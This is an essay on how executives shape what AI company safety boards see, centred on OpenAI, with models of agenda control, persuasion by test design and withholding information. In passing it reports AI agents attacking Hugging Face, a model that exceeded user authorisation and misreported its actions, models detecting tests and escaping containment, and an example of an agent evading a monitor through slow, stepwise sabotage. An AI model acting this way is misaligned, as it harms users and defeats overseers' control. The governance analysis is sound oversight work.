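**Executives' aims differ from the board's.** The attorney general's complaint alleges that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on that, and OpenAI's executives have sometimes chosen delay. In September 2026 the company decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). An agent with those faults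 is also a worse product, so the decision doesn't show what executives would do when safety and sales conflict.

How much executives and directors disagree matters more than whether they disagree. If the executives in the weeks example had wanted eight weeks of testing, even the worst default would have left directors only two weeks from the length they wanted. Repeated dealings can narrow the gap, because executives who will need the board's approval again next month have a reason not to push it too far today. But directors who work with the same executives for years may come to share their views, which would reduce the disagreement without making the board any better at catching mistakes.

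**Directors see only the executives' options.** The evidence for this is strong, but it comes from ordinary companies. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What do Boards Really Do?*, read the minutes of board meetings at companies in which the Israeli government had a controlling stake. The boards saw a single option on 99% of the issues they discussed. According to NBER's summary of the study, *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), the sample was a year of minutes from each of nine companies between 2007 and 2009, with workforces from a few dozen to more than 10,000. The sample is small, the owner is unusual, and the minutes may omit alternatives that people discussed before the meeting or rejected briefly. But even if the true figure were much lower, most directors would still be responding to one plan.

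The directors took an initiative on 8.1% of issues and asked for more information or an update on 8%. OpenAI's SSC has also made its own proposals. OpenAI adopted recommendations from the committee's 90-day review, including outside collaboration and a single safety framework for developing and monitoring models. Directors can propose general rules like these more easily than an alternative plan for one release. To suggest releasing a model without one function, for example, they need to know whether engineers can remove that function and whether users can restore it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit has staff dedicated to helping directors with such work.

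Repeated proposals may strengthen the executives' control of the options. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied an agenda setter who can make a series of proposals, adapting each to what earlier votes have put in place. In their model, the setter gets her favourite outcome whatever the original default was, even though voters anticipate the strategy. The result requires a rich enough set of policies. It would not hold for a united board choosing a number of weeks, since such a board would never vote to move further from ten.

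A release has many terms, and directors may care about different ones. Executives could win a vote on shorter testing from one majority, then a vote on wider access from another, and end up with a package that few directors would have approved as a whole. Directors can guard against this by voting on the complete package at the end. Repeated votes also do not always favour whoever sets the agenda. In some bargaining models, voters who can reopen earlier decisions protect one another's gains because each may need the others' support later.

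Kolter's testimony is the best evidence against the premise that refusal is hard for a board. He said that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice and that the company had not pushed back. Requests for more data had delayed other models without a formal refusal, so directors have an easier option than the yes-or-no vote in the agenda-setter model. The available account of his testimony doesn't say how long the delays lasted or how much the company stood to lose, and he was describing his own committee. Refusing a flagship model after its launch date is public could be much harder.

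A refusal also harms executives, who may change a proposal to avoid one. *How Shareholder Voice Shapes Board Agendas* (Malenko, Masulis and Wang, 2026) examined 1.2 million board proposals at 3,658 Chinese listed companies between 2005 and 2018. It looked at large deals between a company and its insiders, which insiders can use to take money out of the company. Boards with more directors chosen by minority shareholders had fewer such deals on their agendas, even though these directors held on average only 0.67 seats on a nine-member board, too few to win a vote.

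The researchers think insiders feared a fight at the later shareholders' meeting. They tested this using a change after 2014 that made small shareholders' opposition more visible at companies listed in Shenzhen than at those listed in Shanghai. After the change, Shenzhen directors appointed by shareholders with between 4% and 5% of the company, whose opposition had become more visible, had a stronger effect on the agenda. The effect was not clearly different from zero for directors whose backers held slightly more than 5%, whom the change did not cover. But that estimate is very imprecise and doesn't rule out a similar effect, so the explanation is plausible but uncertain.

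If this account is right, a safety board can influence proposals it never sees, because executives drop the ones they expect it to refuse. The Chinese directors could count on a second vote by shareholders. A safety committee needs a comparable threat, such as the power to hold a release, and executives have to believe that it would use that power.

Executives' need for trust should have the same effect, at least if directors can tell when they have been misled. Lupia (1992) identified conditions that help poorly informed voters keep an agenda setter in check, such as when the setter has to give something up to make a proposal, or when someone credible endorses it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) could provide that endorsement. But leadership appoints its members, so a director has reason to give its support less weight than an outsider's, and to pay close attention if it objects.

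The argument is therefore strongest when directors decide late on a single plan, cannot quickly get another, and would have to cancel a public launch to reject it. It is weak when directors can ask for more tests early and executives know they will return to the board with another model in a few months. AI companies release models often, which should help directors but also leaves less time to come up with an alternative.

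### Who writes the agenda, and what gets attention

A committee's chair usually settles its agenda with management. Board Agenda (2024), a publication for directors, advises that the chief executive or company secretary can suggest what needs the board's attention, and notes that management sometimes drafts a committee's agenda when directors are busy. The US directors' association NACD has warned that boards can no longer "wholly defer to management" in deciding what matters (NACD's *Board meeting agenda sample*). Both sources are guidance, not surveys, so they don't show how often management drafts the agenda. A part-time safety committee without its own staff could easily end up deferring to management in the way NACD warns against.

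An item on the agenda still has to compete for time. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that 67% of the issues in the board minutes they studied concerned supervising management. *A configurational perspective of boards' attention structures* examined how boards divide their attention between monitoring managers and providing them with resources, and found that several combinations of board structure, knowledge and outside circumstances led to similar divisions. A company therefore can't assume that one change, such as appointing another expert, will make its directors spend more time on safety.

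Attention is also uneven during the meeting. Pugliese, Nicholson and Bezemer (2014) observed board meetings, interviewed the directors, and found that a few people led the discussion of each item, with different people leading on different items. Directors rated their boards as more effective when participation was broader and more even, although these ratings don't measure whether the boards made better decisions. On a safety board, fewer directors may be testing a proposal than are in the room. If only one of them understands cyber evaluations, the discussion of a cyber risk may depend on whether that person has read the papers.

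One remedy is a standing item, a subject that appears on every agenda whether or not anyone asks for it. If executives must report on safety incidents at each meeting, they have to say something even when they think there is nothing to discuss, and directors can later check what they said. But standing items take up meeting time. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) describes a typical board as having ten members and eight meetings a year, while regulators keep adding subjects that it must oversee, from cybersecurity to climate risk. Each requirement makes sense on its own, but together they crowd the agenda. A dedicated safety committee has more time for the subject, which is a good reason to have one. At eight meetings a year, though, more than six weeks would pass between reports. OpenAI's agents crashed the server and attacked Hugging Face within the same month, so a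 standing item can't replace a trigger for urgent events.

Directors should also be able to add an item themselves. Board Agenda notes that an agenda can change until the board approves it at the start of the meeting. However, a question raised that late will probably get a spoken answer in whatever time is left. Business Law Today's *10 Tips for Agenda Shaping* advises putting the most demanding topics in the first hour, when directors are most engaged, and routine matters at the end. The right to add an item is much more useful if a director can also require a written paper on it and ask the chair to take it early.

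## Drafting before the decision

Once an item is on the agenda, someone writes a paper about it for the directors. This pre-decision drafting involves choosing and wording the evidence, summary and recommendation before the board meets. For a new AI model, the drafters select the tests, condense the results, decide how to express doubt, settle disagreements among executives and recommend one option. Even scrupulous drafters have to make these choices, and any of them can change how directors vote.

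*Path to Astra*, OpenAI's public argument for releasing GPT-6 Astra, shows how much choice drafters have in presenting evidence. It compares most of its safety results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, although a model can be much safer than its predecessor and still not be safe enough to release. Comparing each result with a fixed standard would have conveyed less progress but given readers more help in judging whether to release the model.

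Drafters also choose how to describe their uncertainty. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities in Astra. It might have written, perhaps just as truthfully, that its tests had not confirmed them. Readers might then reasonably have waited for proof of the danger, whereas "cannot rule out" leads them to expect precautions until someone disproves it. OpenAI chose the more cautious wording, so drafting doesn't always favour a quick release.

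### How an honest test can persuade

Executives can influence a board just by choosing which test to run, even if they report every result truthfully and directors understand exactly what the test can do. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the theory with the example of a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and must tell the judge whatever the investigation finds. By designing the investigation to maximize convictions, the prosecutor can get 60% of defendants convicted, although the judge knows that only 30% are guilty.

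Suppose a safety board thinks there is a 60% chance that a model's safeguards are adequate, and will approve a release only if it is at least 90% sure they are. The executives want approval either way, and they choose the test. If they run no test, the board refuses. If they run a perfect test, the board approves the 60% of models that are adequate. The executives do better with a test that passes every adequate model and one in six inadequate ones.

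Out of 300 such models, 180 are adequate and all of them pass. Of the 120 inadequate models, 20 pass. A director who sees a pass therefore knows that the chance of adequate safeguards is 180 out of 200, or

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 1/6) = 0.9,

which is just enough. The board approves 200 of the 300 models, or two-thirds, and one approved model in ten is inadequate.

The directors have made no mistake, but they have gained nothing from the test. A board that requires 90% confidence is in effect treating one inadequate release as nine times as bad as one adequate release is good. If each adequate release counts as +1 and each inadequate one as −9, the board scores 180 − 180 = 0 with the easy test, the same as if it had refused every model. It would have scored 180 with a perfect test.

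More generally, if directors start with confidence *p* that a model is adequate and need confidence *t* to approve it, the executives' best test passes a share *p*(1 − *t*) / [*t*(1 − *p*)] of inadequate models, and the board approves a share *p*/*t* of all models.

| Directors' initial confidence | Confidence needed to approve | Inadequate models that pass | Models approved | Approved models that are inadequate |
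|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 38% | 75% | 20% |
| 60% | 90% | 17% | 67% | 10% |
| 60% | 95% | 8% | 63% | 5% |
| 80% | 90% | 44% | 89% | 10% |

The test is harder to pass when the board is stricter or less trusting. Directors who start out 80% confident will approve based on a test that lets through almost half of the inadequate models.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The executives must commit to a test before they know how the model will perform, and must report the outcome whatever it is. The directors must know how easy the test is, start from the same estimate as the executives, and draw the right conclusion from the result. The executives must want approval even for a model with inadequate safeguards, and be able to build a test with exactly the weakness they want.

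Executives have good reasons to avoid a disastrous release, so they may well choose a better test than the theory predicts. But the theory's assumption that directors know what share of inadequate models the test lets through is too optimistic. Nobody can say with much confidence what that share is for a frontier safety test. If directors believe it is one in six when it is really one in two, they will approve 240 of the 300 models, and a quarter of those will be inadequate.

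If the board chooses the test and loses nothing by testing, it picks the most informative test available. With a perfect test, it approves only the 180 adequate models. If the best available test instead wrongly fails one adequate model in ten and wrongly passes one inadequate model in 60, the board approves 162 adequate models and two inadequate ones, for a score of 144. Executives would still prefer the easy test, which gets 200 models approved instead of 164, so they and the board can disagree about testing even if neither has anything to hide.

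### How doubts shrank in the Columbia briefings

In a large organisation, a result usually goes through several people before it reaches the board, and each of them shortens it. The theory assumes that it arrives intact. The best-documented example of this shortening comes from NASA. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later, killing all seven astronauts. In its *Report*, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) traced what happened to the engineers' doubts during those 16 days.

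A group of engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which NASA had calibrated on much smaller debris. The program predicted that the foam could have gone through the heat-shield tiles. The engineers discounted this, partly because Crater usually overestimated damage. The title of one of their slides stressed that the test data were conservative. The slide gave the sizes only at the bottom, from which a reader could work out that the foam was about 640 times as large as the test pieces. The investigators' report included an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, who noticed that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times with different meanings.

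The engineers presented this work to a manager early on 24 January. An hour later he summarised it aloud, without their charts, as the third topic at a meeting of the Mission Management Team, which was in charge of the flight. The investigators found that nobody offered or asked for the supporting analysis or minority views, and nobody asked a technical question. Managers had already turned down the engineers' attempts to get pictures of the wing. The investigators concluded that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

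This could happen without anyone misleading anyone, because the engineers who had doubts made the slides and began the condensing themselves. An AI company's directors are in some ways worse placed than the NASA managers, since they are further from the tests and meet less often. Their evidence has a similar weakness, because evaluators have to infer how a model will behave in the world from tests under narrower conditions.

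The comparison fails on other points. The shuttle was already in orbit, whereas a safety board can often hold a model back while someone checks. NASA's managers were running a flight, not reviewing a proposal as directors. The investigators also knew afterwards which doubt had mattered. Many of the concerns engineers raise turn out not to matter, and a summary that gave all of them equal space would be useless. Columbia shows that a vital doubt can get lost in a briefing, but a single accident can't show how often that happens, and OpenAI's board papers are not public.

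Executives may also settle a disagreement before anyone drafts a paper for the directors. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reported that two employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep the releases on time. The reporters had seen messages, but their account of what followed relies on unnamed workers. If a paper to the directors recorded only the decision to continue, they would not learn from it that anyone had objected.

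### Safety cases as board papers

A director can test the argument in a safety case without repeating the experiments behind it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts the burden on developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough. NASA's managers reversed that burden. Other developers have adopted parts of the idea. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them.

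The guidelines that OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 are the most detailed public version of a safety case as an internal decision paper. However, they apply to reinforcement learning and do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A director asked to approve a release therefore could not rely on them to get a safety case for it. In November OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases, but did not say which decisions require one.

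A team that wants to start or continue a training run must argue that three kinds of protection work:

- Training must not reward bad behaviour. The team reviews the training data and the automated graders, and tracks whether the model recognises that it is being tested.
- Containment must hold. The team uses versions of the model to attack its own test environment and looks for gaps. It also stores records of what agents did so that nobody can alter them.
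- Monitoring must catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models. If they can't, a safety case for a new run could rely on grades from a model the company no longer trusts.

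*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of who does what. The team training the model appears to write the case. Someone else then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team must reply. The Chinese wording leaves it unclear whether this critic comes from a different team or is another member of the same one. This matters because a critic on the same team would be arguing against a run that they and their colleagues want to finish.

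The case next goes to senior leaders, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. The senior research leader also answers for the safety case in performance reviews. This is a reason to write the case carefully, but it may also make the leader reluctant to veto a run they are responsible for.

The vetoes may be less independent than they look. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that a reorganisation that July put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems, reporting to her. If Glaese and Jain each hold a veto and Jain still reports to Glaese, one veto holder manages the other.

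OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has no veto under the guidelines, but it must have access to the safety case, and auditors must have enough access to verify it. Directors may have to ask for the safety case, as with reports under the 2025 Preparedness Framework. They will also see only cases that nobody vetoed, so each will have the unanimous support of senior executives. If the dissent report stays attached, directors can see what it took to reach that agreement.

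The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called full adoption of the guidelines a large improvement but would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff. He would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Directors reading a case that lists only successful escapes could mistake a well-contained model for a well-behaved one. He also worries about arguments built by enumerating risks. A list can look complete while leaving out a danger nobody thought of, and a polished format may make the omission harder to notice.

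### The dispute over the preparedness team

Somebody has to combine the evidence on separate dangers, but it is not clear who does so at OpenAI. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) relayed a disputed Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* (Adnkronos) added that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had stayed at the company to focus on AI that can improve itself.

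An OpenAI spokesperson denied to Constantin that the team had been disbanded, saying the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. OpenAI gave the same statement to ETV Bharat, which reported it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when Constantin updated her article on 18 August.

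Both sides accept that senior staff lead the work by subject, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. The arrangement may be older than the dispute. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work, while the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) handled all governance (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The change in 2026 may therefore have been small, or OpenAI may have rebuilt a central team in between, which would fit with its hiring Scandinaro to lead one in February 2026.

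Constantin concluded in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture. According to OpenAI, Jain receives all of it, but a manager who gets separate findings may not have time to work out how they interact. A model's hacking ability and its ability to speed up AI research might each be tolerable alone, but a model with both could find ways to copy or alter itself. If each specialist writes about only one danger, the directors' papers will include the combined risk only if Jain or the SAG adds it.

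### The case for executive drafting

Boards have good reason to let executives and their staff write these papers, because they know things that directors would not think to ask about. For example, OpenAI's evaluators built a second exploit test for Astra. A director who had insisted on ExploitBench alone would have got a perfect score and no way to tell how much of it came from memorization.

Safety staff who work alongside developers can also act earlier. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July reorganisation for this reason. According to PYMNTS, he wrote in a memo that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* concedes that a team that arrives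 at the end finds many of the important choices already made, but adds that a separate team can push back against people whose job is to make the model more capable.

Directors also need one coherent argument. If the cybersecurity, biology and monitoring teams each sent their own paper, part-time directors would have to reconcile them, which executives are better able to do. The people who write the plan will usually have to carry it out too, so they have some reason to propose safeguards that work in practice. A board that took over the drafting would lose much of these advantages, so it would do better to leave the drafting to executives and make a few of their choices easier to challenge.

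### Remedies

**Recorded dissent** takes the least effort of these. Anyone who took part in the review and disagrees with the recommendation writes a short statement, which goes to directors unedited. This would have helped in the Columbia case, where managers heard no minority view, but only if someone had been willing to write one. Investigators found that one NASA engineer had drafted a strongly worded email objecting to the refusal to get pictures of the wing but had not sent it.

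Staff at an AI company may hesitate too. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). In an open letter to the board and its safety bodies, the researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who doubt the company's assurance will leave the dissent section blank, and directors may mistake that for agreement. The SAG's chair could be required to tell directors how many members disagreed, without naming them.

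Drafters may be among those who disagree. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with major launches, including Astra's system card. According to the summary of his essay in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he objected to the company's habit of fixing problems only after they emerged. Directors can read an accurate report without learning that its lead writer thinks the company is being reckless.

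**A written opposing case** requires less courage because the critic has been assigned to write it. OpenAI's dissent report is a good model, particularly its request for a separate estimate of the risk. A director with no technical training can do little to resolve a dispute about sandbox design, but if the training team puts the chance of an escape at 1% and the critic puts it at 15%, the director can ask what accounts for the difference. An assigned critic may make only a token effort. Someone other than the training team should choose the critic, who needs the same data as the team and enough time to use it.

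Checking old arguments against what happened would also help. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, are to include reviews of past decisions. If directors could see which earlier warnings had come true, they would know better whose estimates to trust.

**Requiring at least two real options** would address the habit of sending boards a single plan, but executives can easily satisfy the requirement without changing anything. In the earlier example, directors wanted ten weeks of testing and executives wanted two. Executives could offer two weeks or 30, and directors would choose two because it is closer to ten. A real option is one that somebody in the company would be willing to carry out, with a date, a cost and a description of what users would lose. The critic could write the alternative, or directors could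 ask for one at a stated point between the extremes. Preparing a second option takes engineers' time, so it makes more sense for a model near a danger threshold than for a minor update.

**Raw results in an annex** let a director or adviser trace a claim in the summary back to its evidence. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it believed, based on retrospective testing, that its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. A director would need to see that test before relying on the claim. The annex should also state how staff configured the model for each test. Astra's published exploit scores came from a version with wider access to cyber functions than ordinary users have, and a short summary could easily mix results from different versions. Few directors will read hundreds of pages of logs, and executives could hide a bad result in them. A one-page index of every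 test, with failures marked, would probably be more useful than the logs.

**Tests agreed beforehand** deal most directly with the problem in the persuasion theory. Directors can choose from several tests that evaluators propose, each with a pass mark and an explanation of what it would miss. Evaluators can also try a test on earlier models with known faults. OpenAI's traps based on the Hugging Face incident caught GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that they can detect that kind of behaviour, but one such model is far too few to estimate how many others the test would miss.

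The agreement should also fix the number of attempts. Suppose an inadequate model has a one-in-six chance of passing on each attempt. If executives may try three times and report the best result, its chance rises to 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%, assuming the attempts are independent. More than a fifth of the approved models in the earlier example would then be inadequate, instead of a tenth. Evaluators must still be able to replace a test that proves flawed, as they did with ExploitBench. They should explain the change and report both results, because by then the executives may know which test their model would pass.

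## What executives tell the board

A well-argued paper can still mislead directors if it omits a fact that would have changed the vote. Directors seldom notice the omission, because they can't ask about an incident they have never heard of. A missing item is much easier to spot if the company decides in advance what every release proposal must contain.

### What directors need to test a proposal

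None of the company rules described earlier, including Anthropic's, gives a full list of what a safety board must see. A director who wants to test a release proposal needs the following:

- Test results and their limits. This means every result that bears on a danger threshold, the version of the model that staff tested, and the evaluators' own account of what each test could have missed.
- Safeguard failures. Directors need to know what the failures had in common as well as how many there were. A high overall success rate can conceal one kind of attack that usually works.
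- Incidents and near misses. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as an agent that escapes its test environment and finds nothing to attack. Near misses happen more often than accidents, so they give directors more evidence, and earlier.
- Internal disagreement, including who objected (or how many people did), why, and what executives replied.
- Departures from the safety framework. These include any required test that staff skipped or shortened and any approval that came late, with the name of whoever allowed it. Without this item, directors will naturally assume that the company followed its own rules.
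- Commercial deadlines, with the dates on which executives promised them and to whom.
- The cost of delay, week by week, for the company and for others. Holding back a model with strong cybersecurity skills, for example, also keeps it from people who defend computer systems.

Executives should tell the board about deadlines because they affect how far directors can trust the tests. Some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol to meet the May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, three people told reporters anonymously. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, according to the story, carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A director who saw only the test results would have had no reason to ask whether the testers had wanted more time.

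Leaving one item out of a board paper can reverse the decision. Suppose executives propose to release an AI agent. They report that the monitoring system caught 48 of the 50 acts of sabotage that testers had told the agent to attempt. Directors expect about 100 real attempts in the first year and will tolerate ten misses. At a catch rate of 96%, they expect the system to miss only four, so they approve the release.

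The paper leaves out which attempts the monitor missed. In 46 of the tests the model attempted the sabotage all at once, and the monitor caught every attempt. In the other four the model spread it over many small steps, and the monitor caught two. If 60 of the 100 real attempts are slow ones like these, the monitor will miss about 30, three times as many as the directors would accept.

Four tests are too few to establish the true rate, so the directors would do better to ask for more tests of slow sabotage than to reject the model outright. They also need to know the cost of delay to decide whether those tests are worth another three weeks.

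### OpenAI's directors in 2022 and 2023

The best-known dispute over what executives told an AI company's board concerns OpenAI in the year before November 2023, when its directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and he returned within days. The board then governed a nonprofit and had a duty to put the organisation's mission before profit. Several people involved have since described these events publicly, some under oath, and they disagree about much of what happened.

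OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, a director who later voted to dismiss Sam Altman, said in a 2024 podcast that nobody had told the board in advance. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*). She repeated the claim in video testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in 2026 and said she was used to the board not being informed about things, the Daily Journal reported. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Tasha McCauley, another former director, also testified that Altman had not told directors of the decision to launch.

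Altman first responded publicly in an interview reported by SecurityWeek, saying "I disagree with her recollection of events". Executives may also have honestly thought ChatGPT was too minor to bring to the board, since OpenAI presented it as a research preview and had already offered developers models from the same family.

**The GPT-4 features.** This allegation is more serious because it involves a false statement, not just silence. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal first reported it, drawing on interviews with insiders for *The Optimist*, her 2025 book about Altman. A summary of an extract, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, gives her account. In the winter of 2022, Altman told directors that OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

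Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker in 2026, gave a similar account and added that Toner had asked for the documentation and found from it that the joint board had not approved the most controversial features (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*). Both reports rely on what Toner discovered, so neither independently confirms the other. The approval records would settle the matter, but they do not seem to be public.

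Hagey also reported that Altman failed to tell directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported the test, citing Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in India, then acknowledged that it had run small trials there with an early version of the model and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand. This confirms the test and the missing review, but it is less clear what Altman knew about them when he briefed the directors and whether he left them out on purpose.

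Toner also said that Altman had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well these worked. McCauley told the court that the directors had little confidence that the information they received let them make informed decisions. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, Futurism reported. If her account is right, an executive could have unknowingly passed a false statement on to directors.

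Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and added that he felt bad about the misunderstandings (KTVU's *Live updates*). He accepted that trust between him and the directors had broken down. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding who was right, and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground.

Bret Taylor, who became chair of OpenAI's board after Altman's return, replied for the company. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the former directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This contradicts Toner less than it seems to. According to Fortune (2024), she too denied that a technological advance had frightened the board, and said that Altman's dishonesty had eroded its trust. The review's published conclusion covers why the directors acted, but not whether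 anyone told them about ChatGPT or misreported the approvals, and OpenAI has not released the full report.

Even on the account most favourable to Altman, the directors depended heavily on him. Toner called the chief executive the board's "main conduit to the company". A month after Altman's return, OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to send safety reports to directors as well as executives (Reuters, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, 2023). It dropped that promise from the 2025 version.

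### Why a chief executive may tell a strict board less

Even an honest chief executive may have reason to withhold information from the board. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises the chief executive and monitors him. Telling directors more gets him better advice, but it also helps them spot decisions they dislike and makes them more likely to take those decisions away from him. The stricter the board, the more he risks by informing it. The paper concludes that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management, because the chief executive will share more with it.

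Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chief executive gains 10 points from informed advice and loses 40 when he loses control of a decision. An uninformed board overrules him 5% of the time. An informed board overrules him 20% of the time if it is friendly and 50% if it is strict.

| Board | His payoff if he stays silent | His payoff if he informs directors | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, gives advice | −2 | 10 − 8 = 2 | Informs them |
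| Strict, gives advice | −2 | 10 − 20 = −10 | Stays silent |
| Friendly, only monitors | −2 | −8 | Stays silent |
| Strict, only monitors | −2 | −20 | Stays silent |

The strict advisory board overrules the executive less often than the friendly one does (5% of the time, compared with 20%) because it never hears about the things it would have objected to.

The cases in the last two rows are closer to a safety board, whose main task is monitoring. In general, a chief executive informs directors only if their advice is worth more to him than the risk of losing control. A safety board gives him little in return for information, so making it friendlier doesn't persuade him to talk. When a board's advice is worth nothing to him, he will volunteer information only if the board wouldn't act on it. The argument for friendly directors therefore largely fails for a safety board, but the warning that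 executives may stay silent applies more strongly.

Safety boards give some advice, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) did in its 90-day review, and executives may want directors to share responsibility for a risky release. Both are reasons for executives to tell the board more. But the SSC's members also sit on the foundation's full board, so an executive who asks them for advice on one matter may give them grounds to intervene in another. Adams and Ferreira argue that stricter supervision does less harm in countries such as Germany, where companies have separate management and supervisory boards, because the chief executive can get advice from people who don't monitor him.

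A chief executive may have more reason to inform a safety board if the company cannot release a model without the board's approval. Suppose directors who know too little refuse 90% of proposals. The chief executive then loses 36 points by staying silent and 20 by informing even a strict board, so he informs it. This is another reason to prefer a temporary hold to a rule under which the release goes ahead unless directors object.

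Even with a hold, the chief executive could report the good results to directors and leave out the bad ones. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a seller who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie about it. If buyers know which facts the seller has, they assume the worst about any that are left out, so the seller does better to reveal everything. Directors can make the same assumption only if they know which facts to expect. Neither model covers an executive who makes false statements, which is what Toner alleged about the GPT-4 approvals.

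### The duty to have a reporting system

Company law gives directors some responsibility for finding out what executives haven't told them. The leading cases come from Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, including the operating companies of OpenAI and Anthropic. Most are derivative suits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf.

The duty takes its name from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements after the authorities accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Managers had told the directors that the company's contracts with doctors were lawful, and the outside auditor had found no serious weakness in the company's controls. The court thought the case against the directors weak and approved a modest settlement. But it wrote that directors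 must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate system for reporting such matters to them.

Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach their duty if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and the judge in *Caremark* called this theory possibly the hardest in corporate law to win on.

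For years almost nobody got far with such a claim, but the shareholders in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) did. They sued after a 2015 listeria outbreak at Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, in which three people died. According to the shareholders, managers had known of repeated positive tests for listeria, but the board's minutes did not show that they had told the directors. The board had heard favourable news about food safety. It had no committee for the subject, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report problems.

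A lower court dismissed the case because the company had followed food regulations and managers had reported to the board on operations in general. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal, holding that food safety is "mission critical" for a company that makes only ice cream and that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves. The decision allowed the suit to continue but did not find the directors liable.

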